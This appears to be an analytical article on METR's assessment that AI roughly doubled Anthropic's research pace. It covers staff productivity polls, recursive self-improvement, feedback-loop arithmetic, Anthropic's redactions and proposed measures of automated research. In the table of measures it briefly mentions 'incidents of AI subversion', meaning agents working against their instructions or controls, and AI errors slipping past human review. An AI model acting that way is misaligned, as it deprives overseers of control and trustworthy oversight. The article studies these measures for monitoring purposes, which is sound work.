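In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

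Outsiders had doubted even a smaller figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI assistance helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without it. The post calls that very unlikely.

Kwa's guess allows a rough check on the newer figure, assuming that the pace of research rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity. If a 3.5-fold gain in productivity doubles the pace, the power is about 0.55, and a 12-fold gain would make the company about four times as fast, which is outside the range METR considers likely. METR's central estimates imply that AI raises the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which would require researchers to be about three times as productive. The polls therefore support the claim that AI helps, but probably overstate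 how much.

### People and agents working together

METR also concluded that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The acceleration comes mainly from AI that assists people. However, KSL reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that larger autonomous contributions could come soon.

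An agent that improved itself alone would have to find its own weakness, devise a change, test it and decide whether to keep it. At Anthropic, people and agents share those jobs, much as people chose the goals and the tests when Claude Sonnet 5 trained another model. The system being improved is the whole company, including its staff, chips, data and methods. METR had no unchanged copy of the company to use as a control, so it could only compare Anthropic with its own past, and many things besides AI use had also changed.

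The work people still do also limits how fast the company can go. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 20%, the company would be five times as fast (1/0.2). If agents did 90%, it would be ten times as fast. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal while people still did essential work, and each job they handed over would add more speed than the last.

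A company like this can still improve recursively if each new model makes the next one arrive sooner. Whether to call that recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. METR's findings indicate that this has not happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and by that definition it is already under way.

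### Will the acceleration compound?

Mowshowitz expects the stricter kind, full recursive self-improvement, soon. He writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts it perhaps less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of the year. Both forecasts assume that recent trends continue, and Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

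METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

A doubled pace is also different from a pace that keeps rising. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, which predates METR's assessment, argues that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose that a gain of one unit in ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of r units, which in turn produces r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

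1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

and if r is 1 or more, the gains never die out. Feedback that is five to ten times too weak corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't refute Naam's argument. It is the ratio of two average speeds, and it would be the same whether Anthropic's pace had doubled once and then levelled off or had climbed steadily and averaged out at double. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing whether the newest models are pulling further ahead of even the steeper trend. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which is one reason its estimate may be too low. If those signs are confirmed, they count against Naam's argument, but a few months of data are weak evidence for either view.

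Another objection is that the index measures the wrong thing. Its tasks are easy to verify, and Naam has argued that benchmarks overstate what agents do in everyday research, where Anthropic has published less data than OpenAI. METR accepts that this may have inflated its estimate, but replies that the index has also sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, but the objection is a good reason not to extend the estimate to research as a whole.

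The baseline may be the weakest point. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four public measures. The best explanation was a shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Anthropic released its first such model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's comparison period. If the company's pace rose 2.5-fold at that point and then stayed constant, its average from March 2024 to October 2025 would be about 1.6 times the original pace. The year after October 2025 would then look 1.5 times as fast as the period before it, without any new acceleration. A factor of 1.5 is the bottom of METR's interval, so the change of model type could explain much of the measured acceleration but probably not all of it. METR itself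 lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

People who follow the subject closely had expected less, which counts against these objections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They changed their minds after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence, though nobody outside can examine what persuaded them.

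### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it, and METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

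Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

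| Conclusion | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 | The index result, its interval, and public tests of released models |
| Growth in training compute is not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | A summary of the interviews and polls, but little of the reasoning |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight | The conclusion, without the redacted analysis |

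Outsiders can only partly check even the first row. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on models that outsiders can't test.

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the argument either. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

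There is some reason to trust METR's independence. In a separate review, it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold in its safety policy.

### Measures of automated AI research

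Chan and colleagues had proposed a way to make such assessments less dependent on one-off access. In March 2026 they listed more than a dozen measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The measures cover how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it.

| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Trials of people with and without AI | How much AI speeds up particular research tasks |
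| Researchers' use of their time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to checking it |
| Headcount and the distribution of compute | Whether more staff or more experiments explain faster progress |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from wages to computing |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much authority people have handed over |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors got past human checks |
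| Incidents of AI subversion | How often agents work against their instructions or controls |

Chan and colleagues recommend combining the measures, because each one misses some things. For instance, if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Some measures also take more effort than others. A company can easily count its researchers, but running trials or tracing which errors escaped review is much more work.

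METR had access to several of these at Anthropic, including headcount, compute and staff surveys. The summary of its data doesn't mention how researchers divided their time or how many AI errors they missed. Figures on time would be especially useful for assessing the 80% estimate. If researchers now spend their days checking agents' experiments instead of running their own, that would support AI as the cause in a way that a productivity poll can't.

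Some of the measures are too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. A regulator could then compare Anthropic with its rivals, which METR could not do because it assessed only one company. If only one company had sped up, the cause would more likely be its own methods than something the whole industry shared.

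Public contests offer a smaller test that needs nobody's permission. METR's *Notes* describe an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR separated the improvements contributed by people from those contributed by agents. Outsiders can inspect each contribution, but a trick that speeds up the training of a small model may not help with one the size of Claude.
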